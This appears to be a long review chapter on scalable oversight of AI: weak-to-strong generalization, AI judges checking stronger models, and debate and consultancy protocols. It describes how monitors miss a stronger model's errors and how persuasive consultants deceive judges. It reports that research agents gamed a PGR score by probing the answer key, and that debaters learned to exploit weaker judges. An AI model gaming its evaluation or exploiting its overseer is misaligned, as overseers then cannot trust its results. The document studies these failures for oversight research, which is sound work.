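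The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point in space, with squared error as squared distance. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the truth is reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two reachable points is also reachable. The lines from the student's point to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges into the bound.

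The convexity assumption holds when fine-tuning adjusts only a model's last linear layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and doesn't require that the student can represent the truth exactly, but it adds error terms that can matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a strong model on one molecular dataset with labels from each of eight weak models. Each student's error was higher than its supervisor's error minus the misfit, by about 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of just over 1. The supervisor for which that difference was lowest still produced the best student.

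A student's disagreement with its supervisor is not always an improvement. When the experimenters had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. They could also reverse the roles by accident, because with very little pretraining data the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one and gained nothing from being the nominally strong model. An overseer therefore needs some reason besides the disagreement itself to believe that the student is better than she is.

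The bound also guarantees less as the student becomes more flexible. If the student can reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, errors included, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement over the supervisor. It doesn't explain why Burns and colleagues' larger students, which had more capacity to copy errors, copied fewer.

Later papers extended the result to the tasks Burns and colleagues had used. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) derives a version for classification with cross-entropy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the convexity assumption and relates the average gain to the average misfit. It also suggests that students gain more when their predictions are more decisive, which may partly explain why the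 confidence loss helped.

### When theory predicts failure

In theory, the student should gain little under several conditions. The one most relevant to oversight is when the student can learn the supervisor's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, credit Lang and colleagues (2024) with a framework in which the student outperforms the supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Systematic errors with a simple pattern, like the reversed answers on long questions, don't meet that condition because the student can learn them.

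Some training examples must also contain both what the supervisor knows and what only the student can learn. Oh and colleagues analyse simple image-like data in which each example contains an easy clue, a hard clue or both. They illustrate this with photographs of dogs that show the face, the tail or both. The supervisor can use only the face, so it guesses at random when a photograph shows only a tail. When a photograph shows both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the face, and the student can learn from that label to recognise a dog by its tail alone. If too few photographs show both, the student lacks reliable labels for learning about tails.

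This example suggests checking, for any proposed use of the method, whether the overseer correctly labels enough cases that contain the feature she can't recognise, even if she does so for other reasons. If a kind of software flaw never occurs alongside anything a reviewer would notice, her labels contain no information about it.

Too little data can hurt the student, and so can too much data or training. Oh and colleagues' student memorises noise when it has too little data. With plenty, it can become almost perfectly accurate while still disagreeing with many of the labels, but its error returned to near the supervisor's when they trained it until it fitted every label. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that the student improves on its supervisor at an intermediate number of labelled examples. It cites large-scale experiments by Busbridge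 and colleagues (2025) in which additional teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even across a large capability gap. Collecting more labels from a weak overseer is therefore not a dependable remedy.

The supervisor's quality still limits the result. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must perform well on new cases and be well calibrated, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose pretraining has roughly located a useful feature but not identified it exactly. They prove that the student can learn the rest from relatively few weakly labeled examples. But even for a more capable student, their bound on the error cannot fall below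 a level set by the supervisor's errors and the share of training inputs unrelated to the task.

### Did the student already know the answers?

If weak labels mainly bring out abilities the student already has, the results depend on how it acquired them. The main objection to the 2023 experiment is that the models' pretraining data may have contained human-level answers. GPT-4's data probably included science questions much like those in the test sets, and it included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. A student could then beat a GPT-2-level supervisor by reproducing what competent people had written. A superhuman system could not do the same, because its pretraining data will contain no superhuman answers.

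Burns and colleagues accept that this could make their results too optimistic, and they respond with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each student was a simple classifier on top of a frozen network trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students had therefore never seen a category name before AlexNet supplied one.

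| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling with correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The students clearly beat their supervisor, so the effect doesn't require a student that has already seen answers to the task. That answers the narrow form of the objection, but it doesn't show that superhuman knowledge would be as easy to bring out. The image categories reflect visible differences that people already thought worth naming, and a network that learns to organise photographs may well separate them without help. A model may not represent the presence of a hidden danger in a million lines of code as distinctly. The larger student also fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, compared with 3 points for the smaller one. Burns and colleagues call the experiment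 a proof of concept and ask for more systematic work.

### Later tests of the gap

A later study, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026, first released in October 2025), varied the capability gap directly. Its students learned from replies written by the weak model rather than from labels. The method uses two versions of the weak model, from before and after training on preferences about good replies. As the later version writes, the method favours words that this training made more likely. The student first learns to produce these replies and then to prefer them to its own.

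The main comparisons paired a 3-billion-parameter supervisor with a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores below are average win rates on two tests of instruction following.

| | Qwen 2.5 student | Llama 3 student |
|---|---|---|
| Before weak-to-strong training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Plain training, supervisor before preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Plain training, supervisor after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
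| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Two of the older approaches left the students worse than they started. Unlike the models Burns and colleagues started with, which had only been pretrained, these students could already follow instructions, so they had more to lose by imitating a weaker model. The confidence loss's poor results are less surprising given that its designers built it for yes-or-no questions, not for writing whole replies.

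When the experimenters varied the models' sizes, gains shrank as the gap between supervisor and student grew. A 7-billion-parameter student gained much more from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. But they also report that larger students gained more, with a larger improvement from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters than from 1.5 billion to 3 billion.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gap. Narrowing the gap for a given student requires a better supervisor, which would be expected to help anyway. The comparison that favours larger students changed the supervisor as well. The study also reports win rates without a ceiling, and these don't measure how much of each student's ability went unused. Burns and colleagues' language results have the same ambiguity, since PGR rose both when a larger supervisor narrowed the gap and when a larger student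 widened it. Anyone claiming that weak supervision gets better or worse as the gap widens should therefore state which model changed.

### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In an April 2026 Anthropic study, Wen and colleagues tested how far better methods could raise PGR for one pair of models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, and the test included data from sources that neither model had trained on. Existing methods, tuned by hand, reached a PGR of at most 0.23.

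The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent started from a different broad research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing costs.

Many of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal grouping of them. Another, which reached 0.78, estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and combined the supervisor's labels with the student's initial predictions. It then retrained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process. Like the confidence loss, these methods work only if the student's prior knowledge is informative.

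The team tested two of the agents' ideas on separate mathematics and coding datasets, allowing changes to the settings but not the method. The idea that had scored 0.97 worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's untrained guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much weaker.

A test at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied the method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97, to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They found that the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too crude, because the model had to choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They may be right, but they had not tested other ways of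 asking.

The score of 0.97 shows that the low scores of earlier methods on this task were not due to a fundamental limit. The student had nearly all the ability it needed, and labels from a much weaker model were enough to bring it out. The result is also good evidence that AI agents can improve a method quickly when they have a reliable score to work towards.

That score is also the main reason not to treat 0.97 as an estimate of oversight reliability. The agents couldn't see the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice set. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On the coding task, agents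 ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

The transfer to mathematics and code makes it unlikely that the best method was only an artefact of this feedback. But the study covers one pair of small models at one gap, so it doesn't show how PGR would change at a wider gap. An overseer of a superhuman system would also have no answer key for choosing among hundreds of candidate methods. She would have to pick one using evidence from easier tasks and hope that it still worked on harder ones.

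## Checking a stronger system's answers unaided

The simplest way to oversee a system is to read its finished answer and accept or reject it. Developers often give this job to an AI model, which may have to judge without an answer key, tools or anyone pointing out faults.

### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and checked the answers of all 15 models. The questions came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. The overseer read the question and the full worked answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

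Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, so comparing their errors directly with those of weak models would confuse the effect of the model with the difficulty of the question. To avoid this, the team measured detection rates only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each model per question. They measured acceptance rates the same way, using right answers.

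Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest answering models. Detection rates fell sharply as the answering model improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

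That pair is an extreme case, and the overseer and the stronger answering model are both Qwen models, so shared mistakes may explain some of the drop. But detection also fell for nearly every other overseer and in all three subject areas. It still fell when the team reworded the instructions and when the overseers were two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

### Why a stronger model's errors are harder to see

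Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of errors each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving a final answer, and an overseer can notice these faults without being able to solve the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the incomplete list. Nothing in the text looks wrong, so the overseer has to think of the missing case herself to find the error.

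The team had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for these surface errors, and it found fewer as the answering models became more capable. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would take one model's wrong answers and compare detection rates for those with and without surface errors. GPT-4.1-mini may also have overlooked some of the stronger models' contradictions, which would exaggerate the trend.

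The team also sorted the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved them. Acceptance rates rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. Detection rates showed no consistent trend, except in the two models that reasoned at length, whose detection rates also rose on easier questions. The overseers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the given one, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. On hard questions, GPT-4o's reasoning contained this kind of error in 39.1% of its mistaken rejections.

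Harder questions therefore mainly lead the overseer to reject good work, while stronger answering models lead it to approve bad work. An overseer of a frontier system will often face both problems, because people tend to give hard questions to the strongest system they have.

### How much the overseer's own skill helps

An overseer's balanced accuracy, averaged over all questions, rises almost linearly with the share of questions it can solve. Tan and colleagues similarly found in earlier work that models better at solving a set of problems are also better at choosing between two answers to them. But Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship changes with difficulty, with three patterns in the mathematics results.

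| Share of the 15 models' attempts that succeed | Effect of more skill at solving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Levels off | Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both have a balanced accuracy of about 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Steady improvement | An overseer that solves about 80% has a balanced accuracy of about 75%, against 70% for one that solves about 50% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Solve rates no longer separate the overseers | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differ by about 10 points |

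The team calls the hard questions "threshold-limited" and suggests that an overseer must reach some minimum level of skill before further skill improves its checking. This may be right, but none of their overseers clearly passed such a threshold on those questions, so the team observed only that accuracy levelled off. On easy questions, an overseer may know the right answer and still miss a subtle error in someone else's reasoning, so its solve rate is a poor substitute for measuring its detection rate.

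An overseer can do worse than chance. Suppose it chooses a wrong option on a three-option question and accepts only answers that match its own. It will reject every right answer. If the wrong answers are evenly divided between the two wrong options, it will reject only half of the wrong answers, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues think this is why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on their hardest questions in ordinary-language reasoning.

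*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined judges that can't answer the question themselves. It compared judges given no reference answer, their own unchecked answer, or a correct answer written by a person. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed with human graders much less often on questions they couldn't answer, and a correct reference restored much of the agreement. Providing one is useful for grading exams, where someone already knows the answers, but a study that gives its judge an answer key will overstate how well it would do without one.

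### Checking proofs at the frontier

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, mostly proofs, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions and judged 58% of the steps correct. They marked a step wrong if it lacked adequate justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The team then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. The table gives the results for six of the models.

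| Overseer | Acceptance rate (%) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 |

The weakest overseers accepted almost everything. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. But on Zhou and colleagues' hard questions, overseers often rejected right answers. The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. An overseer can compare a final answer with its own, even if its own is wrong, but if it can't prove a theorem, it has nothing that contradicts the proof it is reading.

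The results for gpt-oss-20B are encouraging, because it caught more than half of the wrong steps despite its fairly small size. Longer reasoning raised its score from 59.7 at the lowest effort setting to 70.9 at the highest, on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards high acceptance and high detection together. Majority votes of up to 16 low-effort verdicts hardly improved on one such verdict. For this kind of checking, a developer with spare compute should probably use it for one high-effort verdict rather than many low-effort ones.

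Pandit and colleagues also scored whole solutions, counting a solution as rejected if the overseer marked any step wrong. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but their published figures imply that it identified the first wrong step in only about 68% of them. In roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, then, GPT-5 rejected the solution but put the first error in the wrong place. A developer who used its comments to repair those solutions might change a step that was fine and leave the real mistake in place.

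### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark their own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model marked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. The team takes this as a sign that overseers may not need to be as powerful as the systems they check.

A model's verification rate can exceed its solve rate even if it detects very few wrong steps. If a model gets 58% of its steps right and then approves every step, it will mark 58% of them correctly without checking anything. To beat its solve rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Llama-3.3-70B missed about 90% of the wrong steps in the full set, but it still marked 61% of all steps correctly, compared with 58% for approving everything.

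The test also had no capability gap, since each model checked its own work. Zhou and colleagues kept the overseer fixed and made the answering model stronger, which is closer to the problem of overseeing a more capable system. Both findings can be true. Checking a proof may be easier than writing one at every level of skill, while the errors in a stronger model's proofs are harder for any given overseer to find.

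When the three models checked each other's work, the results mostly supported Zhou and colleagues. All three found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at writing proofs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct, so a model's capability ranking doesn't exactly predict how hard its errors will be to catch.

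All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their detection rates shouldn't be read as estimates for today's models. Better overseers will presumably catch more mistakes, but better answering models will make fewer obvious ones. Which effect is larger will depend on the pair of models and has to be measured.

### Why a weak judge saves few expert labels

Such measurements need answers that someone has already graded accurately, and expert grading is expensive. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade each solution, not counting any review. A developer might hope to have experts grade a small sample and a cheap AI judge grade the rest.

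Judge labels alone are not enough. Kim and colleagues found that a judge underrates models more accurate than itself when its own answers serve as the answer key. It can even reverse their ranking. If several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the most accurate model disagrees with the judge most often and ranks last among them.

Statisticians can correct the judge's bias. They average its scores over a large set of answers, then add the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's on the small labelled sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is worth at most

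1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. They proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, expert labels count at most double, however many verdicts the judge produces.

The table applies their formula to a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. Each judge agrees with the truth no more than 90% of the time, so the limit applies to all three.

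| Judge's acceptance rate | Judge's detection rate | Agreement with the truth | Value of 100 expert labels with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.9% | 100% | 90% | 180 |
| 90% | 40% | 85% | 108 |
| 95% | 17% | 87.2% | 102 |

A judge that detects only 17% of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B does with Qwen3-32B's, would save almost nothing. Yet it would agree with the truth more often than the judge in the row above. This illustrates another result from Dorner and colleagues, that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving.

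The limit applies to estimates of a model's average score, so a weak judge could still be good at checking individual answers. It also assumes that judging and answering are about equally hard. Where checking is much easier, as with factoring, the judge can be right far more often than the model, and the limit no longer applies. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to four. The proof also covers only methods that ignore the content of each question, so a method that learned where the judge tends to fail might do better.

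In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, the maximum saving with yes-or-no verdicts was almost always less than a factor of two, and often much less. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence increased the saving slightly, but it stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

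### Measuring your own overseer's detection rate

The following procedure adapts Zhou and colleagues' design for someone who wants to know how a particular overseer copes with a widening gap.

1. Choose tasks that resemble the intended work and whose answers you can check independently, for example with an answer key, software tests or experts. Keep the correct answers from the overseer.
2. Choose at least four answering models, from one weaker than the overseer to the strongest available. Include more than one developer, so that shared mistakes don't pass for an effect of the gap. Record each model's rating on a general scale and its solve rate on your tasks, and do the same for the overseer.
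3. Collect many answers to each question from every model. Zhou and colleagues used 64. For the detection rate, keep the questions that every model got wrong at least once and draw one wrong answer per model. Do the same with right answers for the acceptance rate, and aim for equal numbers of each.
4. Mix the answers, hide which model wrote them and give the overseer the same instructions and time for each. Decide beforehand how to count unusable verdicts.
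5. Report the acceptance and detection rates separately for each answering model. With 100 wrong answers, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and halving that margin takes about 400. If you have enough questions, report easy and hard ones separately too.
6. Read a sample of the correct rejections to see whether the overseer found the real error.
7. Convert the rates to the mix you expect in use. If the system is right on a share *b* of questions, the acceptance rate is *a* and the detection rate is *d*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

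(1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) + *ba*].

If a system is right 80% of the time and an overseer accepts 95% of its correct answers, catching 68% of the wrong answers reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% overall to about 8% of those accepted. Catching 17% reduces it only to about 18%.

The measurement has to be repeated for each new system, even if the overseer hasn't changed. This also applies to small models trained as judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these can outperform larger general models at judging, but a good score on last year's answers may not carry over to a stronger system's errors. The procedure measures only honest mistakes, so its rates don't apply to a system that is trying to deceive the overseer or has trained against her verdicts.

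## Judging with the help of consultants, debaters and critics

An overseer may recognise an error once someone points it out, even if she would never have found it herself. The systems best able to find such errors are usually about as capable as the one that made them, so she can't simply trust their claims. Researchers have tested several arrangements in which a weaker judge hears from stronger systems and then decides what to believe.

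### One question, five protocols

Suppose a judge is asked how many times the digit 7 appears in the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and must choose between 19 and 20. Nineteen of these numbers contain a 7, but 77 contains two, so the right answer is 20.

- A *judge alone* sees the question and the two answers and picks one.
- In *consultancy*, the experimenters tell a stronger system, the consultant, which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A consultant with 19 might list the ten numbers that end in 7, add the nine others in the seventies and warn the judge not to count 77 twice. She can usually question the consultant, but she hears from nobody else.
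- In *open consultancy*, the consultant picks the answer. A capable one will usually defend 20, but if it has made the mistake itself it will defend 19 just as fluently.
- In *debate*, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and can reply to each other. The one with 20 can point out that the question asks about digits and that 77 has two 7s. In *open debate*, one system picks its answer and the opponent has to take the other.
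- With an *answer plus critic*, one system proposes an answer and a second system, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The critic is free to agree. The judge decides whether the proposed answer is right.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. If the raters can't tell true replies from false ones, this method trains a system to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy also resembles everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

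Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time gives both answers an even chance, as in debate, but it also makes consultancy look worse than it would in practice. A judge who believes whatever a consultant tells her is right 50% of the time when answers are assigned. In open consultancy, she is right as often as the consultant. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that the consultant was right on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article. Debate protects such a judge because she can't believe both sides. A win for debate over assigned consultancy may therefore show little more than that the judge is too trusting, and Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A fairer test of debate is whether it beats the judge alone or open consultancy.

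### Human debaters

The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models far weaker than today's, so the percentages they report are out of date. The differences between protocols may still be informative.

In earlier trials, one or two rounds of debate between people had not made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had also used. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show her short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. She ended the session when she felt ready to judge.

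Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. The most common problem in failed debates, found in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a more skilled debater would presumably have found.

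When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story less than the human debaters did, and it argued poorly for wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

The comparison between the human conditions is imperfect because the team added consultancy partway through data collection, and the mix of participants changed over those months. The 10-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

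### More persuasive debaters

A more capable system will probably also be more persuasive, so it matters whether persuasive skill helps or hurts the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied this skill directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of hidden story, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. To make a debater more persuasive without using the correct answers, they had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one a judge would find most convincing.

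| Judge accuracy (%), most persuasive models | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Extra skill gave more help to the side with the right answer in debate, and to the side with the wrong answer in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

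The design of consultancy accounts for part of the decline. If consultants defend a wrong answer in half their cases and win 90% of all cases, the judge must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers. Her accuracy can't exceed 60%, even if she accepts every right answer. At a win rate of 100%, it must be exactly 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one side wins every debate and that can always be the side defending the right answer.

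Human judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy in debate. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

These results depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would be unable to tell. The AI judges were also about as capable as the debaters and differed only in the information they had.

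### Weaker judges and visible questions

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything but is less skilled than the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater and consultant on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three tasks had an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and image interpretation, the judge could see everything.

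Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. How debate compared with the judge alone depended on whether information was hidden from the judge. When the judges couldn't see the article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate, but all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

On text questions with nothing hidden, debate did little.

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with judging alone |
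|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly more accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Debate therefore succeeded in the story experiments largely because debaters passed on information, which does little to close a gap in reasoning. Judges' accuracy also rose with more persuasive debaters when the article was hidden, but hardly changed when nothing was hidden.

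In open consultancy, where consultants chose which answer to defend, judges tended to accept the choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about equal in the two protocols or higher in open consultancy, because the stronger model had usually chosen correctly. An overseer who cares mainly about detecting wrong answers might still prefer open debate, although overall accuracy doesn't reflect this advantage.

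### Training models to debate

All the AI debaters described so far were ordinary models following instructions. Debate's inventors intended it as a training method in which systems learn to win, and they hoped that honesty would be the best way to do so. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using Llama 3 8B and stories from QuALITY. They had the model write pairs of alternative speeches for the same side of a debate, then trained it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

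Training raised the model's win rate against the other versions from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, although the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answer. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. Trained debaters quoted the story almost twice as much as before, while trained consultants mostly repeated themselves.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo and almost certainly reasoned better than the debaters, so this experiment too had only an information gap. Its most useful result may be a comparison that separates the effects of the different parts of debate.

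| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| Two opposing consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72 |
| Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75 |
| A debate, with replies | 77 |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for each answer, without any exchange between the two sides. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-round debates. Either the models were poor at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations.

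Later results on debate training are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

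### When a critic gives the judge something she lacks

The most informative recent study of skill gaps is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The researchers used problems whose answers a computer can check, so they knew whether each verdict was right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw each problem and proposed answer in full.

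In each debate, the stronger model wrote an answer and a second copy of it acted as critic. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. Neither setup required the model to defend an answer it judged wrong, so debate had no advantage from being compared with consultants that were forced to lie.

The team scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Each F1 score combines recall (the share of answers deserving the verdict that receive it) and precision (the share of answers receiving the verdict that deserve it). Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts every answer. If 70 of 100 answers are right, she scores only 41 out of 100.

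| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
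| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, but hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. On the puzzles, for example, a critic could point to a place in the grid where the proposed rule didn't fit, and the judge could check it.

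The gap in solve rates doesn't explain which pairings succeeded. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate gained 14 points in one and practically nothing in the other. Elasky and colleagues propose a condition with two parts:

1. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the judge sees only the problem and the answer.
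2. The judge must treat a criticism as a claim to check. Repeating it as testimony is not enough.

A critic's usefulness depended on its advantage over the judge, which was slightly negative for gpt-oss and under one point for the smaller Qwen pair. Every debater model was better at checking than at solving, so that alone did not qualify a model as a critic.

To test the second part, the team reviewed judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both judges apparently relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves.

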